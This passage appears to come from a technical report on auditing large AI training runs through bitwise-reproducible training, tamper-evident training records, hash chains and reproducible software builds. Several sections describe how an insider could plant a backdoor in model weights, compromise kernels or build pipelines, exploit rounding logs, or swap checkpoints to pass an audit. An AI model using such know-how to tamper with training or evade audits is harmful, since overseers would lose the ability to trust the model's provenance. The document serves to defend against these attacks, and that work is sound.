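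*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method that lets the trainer's and auditor's chips add numbers in different orders. The resulting rounding differences first appear in the last digits, so if both sides compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after every layer, the rounding should remove the differences before they grow.

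Rounding usually makes the trainer's and auditor's results match, but it fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. As a simplified example, suppose both round to whole numbers. The trainer computes 2.4999 and rounds to 2, while the auditor computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs the decision to round down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

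The auditor should not copy the trainer's rounding direction in every case. If the trainer computes 2.9999 and the auditor computes 3.0001, ordinary rounding gives both of them 3, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "up" would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is further than a threshold τ from the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore". The method works if the difference between the two chips' results is always smaller than both 2τ and the gap between neighbouring rounded values.

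Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on three older NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti), using each possible pair as trainer and auditor. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly every time. Rounding without the log did not stop the runs from diverging. With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

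Storage makes the method hard to scale up. For GPT-2, the compressed log took 18 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the consortium's 20 trillion tokens would need about 700 petabytes, and a model thousands of times larger would need even more because it produces far more numbers per token. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log went unused, but nobody knew in advance which corrections those would be. Srivastava and colleagues left training on several GPUs at once to future work.

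A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the log. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can work out which of the auditor's results will fall close to a rounding boundary, and choose which way each one is rounded. With n such results, there are 2ⁿ possible models that would all pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues ask for more research on this, but think the danger is limited because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings and because n is small. The second reason is weak, since at 20 corrections a step, the roughly 2,000 steps of the GPT-2 test already make n about 40,000. However, each choice changes only a last digit, and finding a combination that plants a particular backdoor would be very hard.

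### Sums that come out exact

A sum computed without rounding gives the same answer in any order and on any chip. Exact arithmetic can be slow, but CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues built for the 4-bit format MXFP4, avoids much of the slowdown by checking whether the chip's ordinary arithmetic has already produced the exact answer.

The check relies on how few values MXFP4 allows. All of them are multiples of one half, times a shared scale that is a power of two. In a suitable unit, every entry of a matrix is therefore an integer. Chips usually add up MXFP4 products in 32-bit floating point, which represents every integer up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. So if the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴,

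T = |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴

then no partial sum, in any order, can need rounding.

Multiplying the rows a = (12, −12, 3, 1) and b = (8, 8, 2, 1) entry by entry gives 96, −96, 6 and 1, which sum to 7. Their absolute values add up to T = 199, so every partial sum lies between −199 and 199 and the chip's answer must be exact. The bound uses absolute values because partial sums can be much larger than the total. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1, but a chip that adds from left to right has to round 16,777,217 and ends with 0.

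Computing T for every sum would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum first tries a cheaper upper bound. While it converts each row to MXFP4, it notes the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). Then

T ≤ the smallest of LₐM_b, MₐL_b and √(QₐQ_b)

In the example these are 224, 228 and about 199.1, all far below the limit. The same three numbers for a row work for every sum that uses that row. If the bound is too high, CertiSum tries tighter ones, and if those fail, it recomputes the sum exactly by splitting it into shorter pieces or using wider numbers. When a sum is split across several accelerators, each keeps its part exact, and CertiSum rounds only once, after combining the parts. It also assigns numbers to 32-number blocks by their position in the whole matrix, so dividing the matrix among more GPUs doesn't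 change the scales.

Other parts of a training step need rounding rules that both vendors' chips follow. Rhyner and colleagues used shared lookup tables for some functions and a common, correctly rounded exponential for the loss.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200, using either one or four GPUs. With CertiSum, the losses matched bit for bit at every step on both web text and source code, as did the final weights and optimizer values. With the vendors' own MXFP4 software, the losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and by as much as 20% at one point. CertiSum also kept the results identical in the AMD-only test that changed the GPU layout every 40 steps, where ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic had drifted.

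The two tests together do not fully cover an auditor who uses both a different vendor's chips and a different layout. The four-GPU arrangement in the cross-vendor test didn't split any sum between GPUs, and the runs that did split sums used only AMD hardware. Mathematically, the combination should work if each chip's adder keeps at least 24 significant bits, which Rhyner and colleagues treat as an assumption to check on every new platform.

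On the MI350X, exactness lengthened training steps by 11.8% to 60.5% at the larger input shapes and by 15.4% to 77.3% at the smaller ones, compared with the same software without it. The published results cover models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and include no speeds for NVIDIA's chip. CertiSum skips its quick check for attention and nearly all weight-gradient calculations, although 99.2% of the sums in one test would have fitted within the limit. It sends these calculations straight to slower exact routines, which account for 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic. Even so, at the larger shapes it ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 training, because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster.

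For an audit, this is a much better tradeoff than OPEN-1B's, if the developer is willing to train in four bits. It also makes independent auditing easier. Each sum's correct result is the exact total, rounded once, so an auditor can compute it with separately written software, without knowing the order in which the trainer's chips added the numbers. Wider formats would benefit less. Rhyner and colleagues expect the method to carry over to 8-bit numbers, but with the low-compute check failing more often.

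### Emulating the trainer's chip

Hawkeye requires no changes to the trainer's hardware. Badash and colleagues determined by experiment how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add numbers, then wrote a program that adds them the same way on a CPU. The method imposes no overhead on the original run and could even be applied to a run that finished before anyone planned an audit, if the records are good enough.

They feed a Tensor Core small matrices, each chosen to reveal one detail of its arithmetic. To find the order of additions, they set some of the 16 products that the circuit adds to large numbers that cancel, and the rest to tiny numbers. If the circuit sums the large numbers on their own first, they cancel before any tiny number is added, and the result is the same as if they had been zeros. If the circuit adds a tiny number partway through the group, rounding discards it and the result changes.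 Trying every possible group reveals which products the circuit combines first and how it joins those partial sums. Further tests find how many digits the circuit keeps, which way it rounds, when it converts intermediate results to a standard format, and how it handles subnormals.

The emulator reproduced every result in tests on three generations of NVIDIA chips and in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, including multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Badash and colleagues write that the auditor only has to know which GPU the trainer used. That is enough to emulate the circuit, but a training step also depends on how the software splits large matrices into pieces for the circuit and how the cluster combines the results. Badash and colleagues treat the order of operations in software as a separate problem that developers can solve by enforcing a fixed order. An auditor of a run that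 relied on cuBLAS would also need to recover how that library split the matrices and ordered the operations.

Emulation is too slow for anything but small pieces of a run. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye as an order of magnitude slower than normal execution, and replacing a cluster with ordinary processors would widen the gap greatly. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one step of the consortium's run takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that emulated a trillion operations a second would need 19 years for that step. Emulation could be useful once a dispute has narrowed to a single matrix multiplication, because someone without NVIDIA hardware could use it to determine which side computed the result correctly.

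### The distance to a frontier run

OPEN-1B and CertiSum have gone furthest in practice. Set against the consortium's run, both are small:

| | OPEN-1B | CertiSum, AMD against NVIDIA | Consortium's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.61 billion | 8 billion | 1 trillion |
| Steps | 80,957 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Tokens per step | 3.1 to 9.4 million | 4,096 | 100 million |
| Total tokens | 400 billion | 0.8 million | 20 trillion |
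| Accelerators | 48 | 1 or 4 of each make | about 35,000 |

The last figure assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days. By the same rule of thumb, the consortium's run takes about 31,000 times as much computation as OPEN-1B's and three billion times as much as CertiSum's 200 steps.

Some of this gap may be harmless. Exact addition stays exact over any number of steps, and OPEN-1B's run was already fairly long, with 40% as many steps as the consortium's. A longer run mainly gives rare events more chances to occur, such as an unusual batch that triggers an untested routine.

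Model size is a further obstacle. OPEN-1B can be replayed on one device because its weights and optimizer values take up only about 16 gigabytes. In the same formats, a trillion-parameter model needs 10 terabytes, while the MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory. The auditor would need a cluster, and therefore a second piece of software that divides the model differently but still produces the same bits. Communication may also scale badly. OPEN-1B's fixed order for combining results took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's method on two nodes and 3.54 times as long on six. It sends the whole gradient in every round, and the number of rounds grows with the number of nodes, reaching 12 at 4,096 nodes.

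The architectures are simpler as well. OPEN-1B splits only the data and the stored weights across GPUs, whereas training a trillion-parameter model also requires splitting individual matrix multiplications. CertiSum splits these too, but across at most four GPUs. Neither project trained a mixture-of-experts model, for which DeepSeek needed special code.

For a run of this size, the consortium's safest plan at present is to replay stretches of training on a second cluster that has the same chips, software and layout but is controlled by another member. If training takes 100 days, replaying 100 steps occupies such a cluster for about 72 minutes. Renting the cluster from the trainer's own supplier would make the check less independent. *Verde* warns that parties checking one another may share faults if they use the same outside data centre.

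## What a training record must contain for a run to be replayed

A second cluster can replay part of the consortium's run only if the trainer has kept everything that part depends on. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed such a record, which he called a training transcript, so that governments could check whether developers obey rules on large training runs. The transcript contains metadata (settings, random seed and loss function), the batches of training data in order, and checkpoints saved during the run.

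Shavit expected an inspector's repeat of a segment to match only approximately, because of hardware noise. An auditor who wants identical bits needs more detail:

| Item in the record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, or the seed and generator that produced them | Nobody can replay the first stretch or rule out a start from a tampered model |
| Full training state at each checkpoint | The replay starts with the right weights but updates them differently |
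| Tokens in the order the run used them | The auditor computes gradients on different batches |
| Tokenizer and filtering output | The same raw documents turn into different tokens |
| Code, settings and library versions | The auditor runs a different program |
| Kernel choices | Sums run in a different order, so the last bits differ |
| Parallelism layout for each stretch | Sums split in different places |
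| State of the random generators | Shuffling and stochastic rounding draw different numbers |
| Log of irregular events | The auditor replays the plan instead of the actual run |

The initial weights matter because a replay checks only the steps that follow. An insider could present a model that already has a backdoor as the random starting point, and every later step would still match the record. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known generator, so that anyone can regenerate them. The partners could also choose the seed together, which would stop an insider from picking one to their advantage.

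A checkpoint with only the weights is enough to run a model but not to continue its training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for auditing fine-tuning, therefore save the full training state. Suppose that for one weight, Adam's running averages are 0.02 for past gradients and 0.0004 for their squares, and the next gradient is −0.01. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the averages become

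0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.01) = 0.017

0.95 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000385

Adam divides its running average of the gradients by the square root of its running average of the squared gradients. In the original run this gives about 0.87, so Adam lowers the weight by 0.87 times the learning rate. If an auditor starts with empty averages, Adam uses only the new gradient, which is negative. The result is then −1, and the weight rises by the full learning rate.

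The safest way to record the data is to keep the finished token stream. If the trainer keeps only the raw documents and the processing programs, the auditor has to reproduce the output of every filter exactly, and some filters are themselves trained models. At 4 bytes a token, the consortium's 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which is little compared with the checkpoints. The raw documents are still useful for tracing the source of a suspicious passage. A seeded rule can set the order of the data, as in OPEN-1B's data stream. The record also needs more than library version numbers, because two builds of the same source code can differ.

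Some changes to a model are not training steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes several such changes to the largest, which has 375 billion parameters. Halfway through pre-training, the team changed the data mix, threw away the optimizer's averages and raised the learning rate again from near zero. The next stage started from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart. An auditor who didn't know about the averaging would find weights that no training step had produced.

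### Crashes, repairs and rollbacks

Published logs show that large runs stop often. *OPT* (2022), on Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, reports at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of over 100 machines within two months, and estimates more than 70 automatic restarts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs. When a single GPU failed, the whole job stopped until engineers swapped in a spare machine and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

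Replacing a machine with an identical one need not change the exact numerical result of a training run, but a new driver can, and *TrainMover* (2024) lists driver and firmware updates among the common interruptions. The trainer should therefore log the software on every machine after each restart.

The log should also show which machine did which work, so that an auditor can test the machine if a replay differs from the original run. A hardware fault that produced a plausible wrong number would make the replay differ at that step, just as tampering would. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) attributes most hardware failures to GPUs with corrupted memory, which did not always raise an error code. The affected computations typically returned an invalid number, which is easy to notice. If one had returned a plausible number instead, the Falcon team could not have identified the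 faulty machine, because its cloud provider assigned a new, anonymous set of machines at each restart.

Loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) cause more trouble for a replay, because engineers often respond by changing the run. The OPT team lowered the learning rate, went back to an earlier checkpoint, and reduced the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a Chinese model with about 300 billion parameters, describes skipping the update and scattering that batch's data randomly among later batches, which changes the planned token order.

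Skipped training steps are easiest to replay when a fixed rule triggers them. Donaghy and colleagues programmed OPEN-1B's software to skip five steps whenever the gradient's overall size exceeded 5, which happened twice, so an auditor who runs the same code gets the same skips. K2-Horizon's monitoring software instead checked the loss every 30 minutes of clock time. A replay can't reproduce that timing, so the log has to show when such a monitor acted.

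The 375-billion-parameter run also shows how complicated a run's history can become. *K2-Horizon* counts 40 rollbacks (returns to a checkpoint before the latest one), the longest of which undid 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked again there or within the next four steps. Going back to step 196,000 solved the problem, but more spikes followed, and the run later resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times.

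These retries were probably not bitwise deterministic, because attempts from the same checkpoint ended differently. In a deterministic run, the same spike would recur, even after a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, until the trainer changed a batch, a setting or a seed. A trainer who adopts determinism for audits will therefore have to make such changes deliberately to get past a spike, and log each one.

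Retries also let an insider run a stretch of training forty times with slightly different results and keep the preferred one, much like picking a seed after seeing the outcome. The record should therefore include abandoned branches, with at least the starting checkpoint, the final hash and the reason for stopping each one. The K2-Horizon team kept enough logs to count 184 spikes on abandoned branches in the first phase, compared with 83 on the path to the final model. Such logs need to include the loss at every step. The Falcon report warns that many web-based monitoring tools show only a sample of the measurements and can hide spikes.

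### How an unlogged change looks to an auditor

Suppose an engineer lowers the learning rate by a fifth at step 90,040 to stabilize the loss and forgets to log the change. An auditor who replays the run from the checkpoint at step 90,000 will reproduce the trainer's weights up to step 90,040 but get different weights afterwards, because the auditor's software uses the recorded rate. Replays from later checkpoints will also fail to match for as long as the lower rate applies, whereas a single edit to the weights would cause a mismatch only in the stretch where it was made.

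The engineer can then explain what happened, and the auditor can test the explanation by repeating the stretch with the lower rate. If the bits match, the explanation accounts for the whole difference. A match doesn't show whether the engineer forgot to log the change or hid it.

Skipped updates raise the same problem. Xia and colleagues deliberately skipped one while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The trainer's record showed no change in the weights at that step, but the replay did, so the auditing program rejected the step. Since some developers skip updates routinely, a log entry may be the only difference between a normal repair and a violation. *K2-Horizon* separates automatic restarts from interventions, which it defines as deliberate human changes to the configuration, data or code. The consortium could require a name, a reason and a second person's approval for every intervention.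 An insider could still log a harmful change with an innocent-sounding reason, and the replay would match.

### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

Hashes expose any later edit to the record. A cryptographic hash, written H below, is often 32 bytes long regardless of file size, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The trainer commits to the file without revealing it by publishing its hash. If the contents are easy to guess, as a learning rate is, the trainer first adds a long random number, called a salt, so that an outsider can't identify them by hashing every likely value.

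Take a run of four steps whose records have the hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. A hash chain combines each with everything before it:

c₁ = H(h₁)

c₂ = H(c₁, h₂)

c₃ = H(c₂, h₃)

c₄ = H(c₃, h₄)

If the trainer later edits the second record, h₂ changes, and so do c₂, c₃ and c₄. Swapping two records also changes c₄. A partner who holds only c₄ can therefore detect any change to the four records or their order. Chains suit a run in progress because the trainer can add a link after every step and publish the latest value at any time.

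A Merkle tree combines the same hashes in pairs:

a = H(h₁, h₂)

b = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(a, b)

To prove that the third record belongs to the run, the trainer gives the auditor that record, h₄ and a. The auditor computes h₃, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The other three records stay private. For 200,000 steps, the proof needs only 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. A tree also makes it easier to hash a large checkpoint, because each accelerator can hash its own part and the software combines the results. With about 35,000 accelerators, each part of the consortium's checkpoint would be roughly 340 megabytes.

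Xia and colleagues use both structures. Their record of each step contains:

- a fingerprint of the agreed settings
- hashes of the training state before and after the step
- the batch's position, with a proof that it belongs to the agreed dataset
- a link to the previous record
- the reported loss, size of the update and learning rate

Anything missing from the record is something a replay can't check. Without a hash of the batch, for example, the trainer could use data that nobody had agreed to. In tests that involved training only a small add-on to each model, hashing and committing added less than 1% to the time per step. Hashing the full state of a large model takes more computation.

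A trainer can hash a false record. The hashes show only that the record hasn't changed since the trainer published them, so the auditor still has to replay the training steps to check whether the record is true.

### Fixing the record before the auditor chooses

The trainer has to commit to the record before the auditor announces which stretch will be checked. Otherwise, the insider who changed the weights during step 120,050 could learn that this stretch had been chosen, run it again honestly, and file the clean result as the checkpoint for step 120,100. The stretch would then match. The next stretch would not, because it really started from the altered weights, but the auditor isn't checking it.

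In the protocol that Xia and colleagues propose, the trainer seals the record and the auditor acknowledges it before a public randomness service publishes a random number. The auditor hashes that number together with the last value of the chain and uses the result to select the steps. This works only if the trainer can't prepare several sealed records and pick one after seeing the number. Their simpler prototype drew its random numbers on the auditor's own machine.

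Shavit suggests the trainer could also commit to the settings and batches before the first step. Nobody knows at that point which weights will result, so the trainer can't invent a history that leads to them. He notes that this method is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the training data may not exist in advance. It also conflicts with the repairs that long runs need, since skipping even one batch departs from the committed plan.

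The consortium could combine the two approaches. The trainer would commit to a plan at the start and add every departure from it to the chain as it happens. A rollback would add an entry without erasing earlier ones. The trainer would also publish the chain's latest value with each checkpoint, about every 72 minutes in a 100-day run, so an insider would have no longer than that to invent an excuse for a change.

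Every partner should hold the published hashes, which take up 32 bytes a step, or 6.4 megabytes for the whole run. If several partners hold them, nobody can replace a checkpoint unnoticed, but someone can still delete one. Shavit leaves the checkpoints with the trainer until inspection and treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Xia and colleagues likewise count missing files as a failed audit. But disks fail, and the partners would struggle to settle a dispute over a lost file. A second partner could store an encrypted copy while a third held the key, so that neither could read the weights alone and the trainer could not destroy the evidence.

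### How much storage the checkpoints need

With 32-bit weights and two 32-bit optimizer values for each, a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model therefore takes 12 terabytes, and 2,000 of them take 24 petabytes. Sending each checkpoint to another member before the next is ready requires a connection of about 2.8 gigabytes a second over 100 days.

Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage in proportion, but lengthens the shortest stretch that an auditor can replay from one stored checkpoint to the next:

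| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to replay one stretch on an equal cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 24 petabytes | 72 minutes |
| 250 | 800 | 9.6 petabytes | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.4 petabytes | 12 hours |
| 5,000 | 40 | 0.48 petabytes | 2.5 days |

To check one particular step, an auditor has to replay about half a stretch on average, which is about 50 steps in the first row and about 2,500 in the last.

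Developers already face this tradeoff. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could roll back easily, but later deleted most of them and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. By the same arithmetic, keeping every checkpoint from the 375-billion-parameter model's 450,000 pre-training steps would have taken about 8 petabytes.

If the run is deterministic, the trainer can delete most checkpoints and still allow short checks, because it can rebuild any deleted checkpoint exactly. This isn't possible in a nondeterministic run. For example, the trainer might publish a hash every 100 steps but keep a full checkpoint only every 5,000. If the auditor asks for step 123,400, the trainer starts from step 120,000, runs 3,400 steps and hands over the result. The auditor compares its hash with the published one and then replays only the next 100 steps. The auditor doesn't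 have to trust the trainer's rebuild, because only the original state will match the hash. If someone altered the weights between steps 120,000 and 123,400, rerunning the recorded code and data won't reproduce the published hash, and the trainer's own staff may be the first to notice.

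## Reproducible builds of the training software

Even if a training record lists every library and version, the auditor may still run code that nobody has checked. The partners review source code, but accelerators run the binaries that a compiler produces from it. An insider who controls the machine that compiles the consortium's training software could add a few instructions to one kernel, so that it alters the gradient whenever a particular batch appears, without changing the source code. If the auditor replays the run in the trainer's own container (a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs), the kernel makes the same change again and the weights match, so the replay does not detect the tampering.

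A signature on the container doesn't help if the insider controls the system that signs it. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting applications to language models, and published a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials and access keys. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a compromised pipeline can still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate build system made the file.

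Reproducible builds let the partners check the binary itself. *Definitions*, published by the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the resulting files. Two members of the consortium could each compile the training software on their own machines and compare hashes with the binaries on the cluster. If all the hashes agree, the binaries are what that source produces in that environment, and nobody made a change on just one of the build machines. The partners have to make this comparison rather than rely on the trainer's assurance that it would succeed. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* reserves "verified" for builds that someone independent has reproduced.

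A match doesn't show that the source code is trustworthy. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk by a long-time contributor to the project, notes that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression library, hid a backdoor in the official source release, and a rebuild from that release would have reproduced it. Comparing builds would also fail to detect a compromised compiler if both partners used it.

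### Why two builds of the same source differ

Most differences between builds are harmless, but they change the hash just as an attack would. Levsen names timestamps and build paths as the most common causes. Typical problems and their repairs are:

- Many tools write the current time into the files they produce. Builders can set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives the tools a fixed time to use instead.
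- A binary may contain the name of the directory where someone compiled it, such as /home/anna/train. Builders can agree on one path or have the compiler leave it out.
- Two disks may list the same source files in different orders, so the compiled pieces end up in different places. Sorting the list first removes the difference.
- A build that asks for the latest version of a library may get a different one next month. A lock file names the exact version of every dependency.

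The Reproducible Builds project maintains tools for finding these faults. One, disorderfs, makes a file system behave unpredictably, so a build that depends on file order fails straight away. Another, diffoscope, shows where two files differ.

Even a fully pinned build can stop working if its dependencies disappear. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study in which Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. The build succeeded for 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the original set still reproduced. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. The consortium should therefore store a copy of every dependency alongside the list of versions.

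### What Debian has achieved

The current effort grew out of Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages. When Debian builds a package, it saves a .buildinfo file that describes the build environment. A separate service uses this file to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the copy that users download. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors matched in forky, the release then in preparation, and 95.6% matched in trixie, the stable release.

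Debian also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages as passing it on PC processors. The first test is closer to what an auditor needs, because it concerns the binaries that people run, as Gevers, of Debian's release team, argued in an email to developers. The stress test better predicts which builds will fail on a new machine.

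Reaching these rates took more than a decade of repairs, and Debian now has a rule to protect them. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since 9 May new packages can't enter the staging area for the next release unless they reproduce. Existing packages that stop reproducing can't move forward either. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that never reproduced may stay for now. The consortium could adopt a stricter rule under which no binary goes onto the cluster until two members have built it separately and obtained the same hash.

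Python packages, on which most AI software depends, are much less reproducible. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases from PyPI, the main Python registry, with each of two automated tools. The first tool produced a package for 68.0% of the releases, and 15.4% of those packages were identical to the published ones. The second produced a package for 56.5%, of which 19.1% were identical. Each tool therefore reproduced roughly one release in ten.

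Much of the mismatch comes from packaging details. A Python package contains a line naming the tool that built it and a list of hashes of its other files. A different version of the build tool changes the line, which changes the list. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores these differences but still compares the code. Among rebuilds that started from matching source, it classified 60.2% and 78.9% as equivalent to the published package.

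Finding the right source code can also be difficult. For one release of freezegun, a testing library, a tool used the signed build record to find the commit (saved state of the code) that had triggered the release. The maintainers' process had updated the version number in a later commit, so the tool built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. The consortium can avoid this by recording the exact commit from which it compiled each component.

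### Which parts of a training stack the partners can rebuild

Cesarano and Monperrus measured a sample AI stack of 48 open-source projects, ranging from data collection to serving a finished model. Including dependencies, the stack contained 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, nearly four-fifths of which came in through indirect dependencies. Debian tests more than three times as many packages, so the number of packages alone shouldn't rule out rebuilding the stack. The harder problem is that a training stack contains some parts whose source the partners can't get and others that don't exist until the run starts.

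| Part of the stack | Can the partners rebuild it? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages without compiled parts | Often, though the hash may differ | Build from the recorded commit and compare the code |
| Compiled open-source software, such as PyTorch and NCCL | In principle, with the same compiler | Have two members build it and compare hashes |
| Container image | Only its open layers | Rebuild those and pin the vendor's base image by hash |
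| Kernels compiled during the run | In principle, with the same compiler, driver and chip model | Compile them in advance, compare and hash them |
| Autotuning cache | Not reliably, because it depends on timing | Hash the saved file and use it in both runs |
| cuBLAS, cuDNN and closed parts of the driver | No | Pin by hash |
| Firmware and GPU microcode | No | Pin by hash, or record the version that the device reports |

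The second row probably needs the most work. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled components, because these are hard to reproduce and neither tool builds them. Nobody seems to have published comparable rebuild rates for the compiled parts of a training stack.

Containers make it easy to give two clusters the same software, but they can make the software's origin hard to trace. One image often builds on several others and installs packages from several registries, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus no single list covers everything inside. Many teams start from a base image that NVIDIA supplies, so an update to that image changes the environment of every job built on it. The partners should identify the image by its hash, since the publisher can move a version label to a different image.

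The container's hash doesn't cover kernels that the software compiles while it runs. A just-in-time compiler such as Triton's produces a kernel when the training program first needs it, often on the cluster itself, and saves it in a cache. An insider with access to the cluster could replace a cached kernel without changing the container. The trainer can prevent this by compiling the kernels beforehand, publishing their hashes, and logging any new kernel that a changed batch shape requires.

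An autotuning cache is less dangerous if it holds only choices between kernels. Rerunning the autotuner may not reproduce the cache, but if the partners have already checked all the candidate kernels, someone who edits the cache can only switch between legitimate ones, which affects speed and rounding.

Pinning a closed library by hash ensures that the trainer and auditor use the same file, but they must still trust its contents. A hidden fault in cuBLAS would affect both runs equally. Developers can remove some of these dependencies, as DeepSeek did when it replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library. A replay on another vendor's chips also tests the closed parts, because the two machines don't share them. CertiSum's runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware ended with identical weights, which is also evidence that neither vendor's closed software altered the result during those 200 steps.

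Independent builds are useful even when their hashes differ. If an auditor compiles the software separately and a bitwise replay still gives the recorded weights, the differences between the two binaries didn't affect the steps the auditor repeated. But if the weights differ, the auditor can't immediately tell whether the cause is tampering or a compiler that ordered the arithmetic differently. Identical binaries rule out the compiler as the cause before anyone uses cluster time on a replay.

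### Compiling a program and training a model

Training resembles compilation in that a fixed procedure turns declared inputs into a file that people can't easily read. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, builds on this comparison. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to provide its source, and Hatta argues that this protected users only because they could get from the source to the binary by a known process. For AI models, Hatta therefore proposes reproducible training, with requirements that include:

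- a complete list of inputs, including the exact training data
- a deterministic process, or a stated numerical tolerance where determinism isn't feasible
- a record of the software tools and hardware
- outside bodies that repeat runs and publish hashes of the results

In this comparison, the data, code, settings and seed are the source code, the training software and cluster are the compiler, and the weights are the binary. Some of the faults are also similar. The result of a sum can depend on which processor finishes first, much as a build can depend on the order in which a disk lists its files. Engineers can fix both by imposing an order.

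Small differences between two results are harder to handle in training than in compilation. A timestamp changes a few bytes in a known place in a compiled program, so a tool can ignore those bytes and compare the rest. In training, a rounding difference at one step affects every later step and can change nearly all the weights. A tool can't isolate the affected part and compare the rest, so a method like Dietrich and White's has no counterpart for weights.

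Repeating a training run also takes far more computation than rebuilding a package. Dietrich and White made about 20,900 rebuild attempts in around 24 days on one 12-core Apple machine, or less than two minutes per attempt. A full replay of the consortium's run would occupy about 35,000 accelerators for 100 days. A training team therefore can't find faults by repeating whole runs, as Debian's contributors could by rebuilding a package after every attempted repair. Hatta accepts that most organisations couldn't afford to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full, and suggests letting outsiders repeat only samples of the training.

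For anyone worried about insiders, the most serious difference is that people can learn less from training data than from source code. A reviewer can read source code and work out what most of it does, though reviewers miss things, as they did with xz. Nobody can read 20 trillion tokens, and even someone who did couldn't say how a particular document would affect the model. A reproduced training run therefore connects the weights to a dataset that people mostly can't examine.

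### Whether a hash mismatch can reveal a tampered model

Cesarano and Monperrus go further and argue that an outside party can't expose tampering with a trained model by repeating the training and comparing hashes. In their example, an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint with valid signatures. An investigator repeats the run on clean machines and gets different weights. But the weights would also have differed if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

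This reasoning is sound for nondeterministic training, but several results contradict Cesarano and Monperrus's view that nondeterminism is inherent in training, for which they cite a 2020 study of variance by Pham and colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues had already matched weights exactly across different GPUs in 2024, and Hatta cites 2022 work in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models. OPEN-1B and CertiSum have since extended bitwise-reproducible training to a complete pre-training run and to chips from two vendors. In systems like these, repeating the training honestly produces the same bits, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate.

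The claim still fairly describes what an outsider can do with most large models today. An outsider can't make a finished run deterministic, and usually lacks the data and the training record. The consortium is better placed because its members can require deterministic software and a full record before training begins.

Cesarano and Monperrus also propose a fallback called compositional verification. The partners would separate out the stages that give repeatable results, such as preparing the data and converting the finished weights to a smaller format, and check those by hash. They would need signed statements about the process only for training. Two members of the consortium could, for example, prepare the token stream independently and compare hashes before the first training step. If the kernels are deterministic, the partners could check training by hash too. Otherwise, they would have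 to rely on signed statements from the cluster, which an attacker who controls the cluster may also be able to produce.

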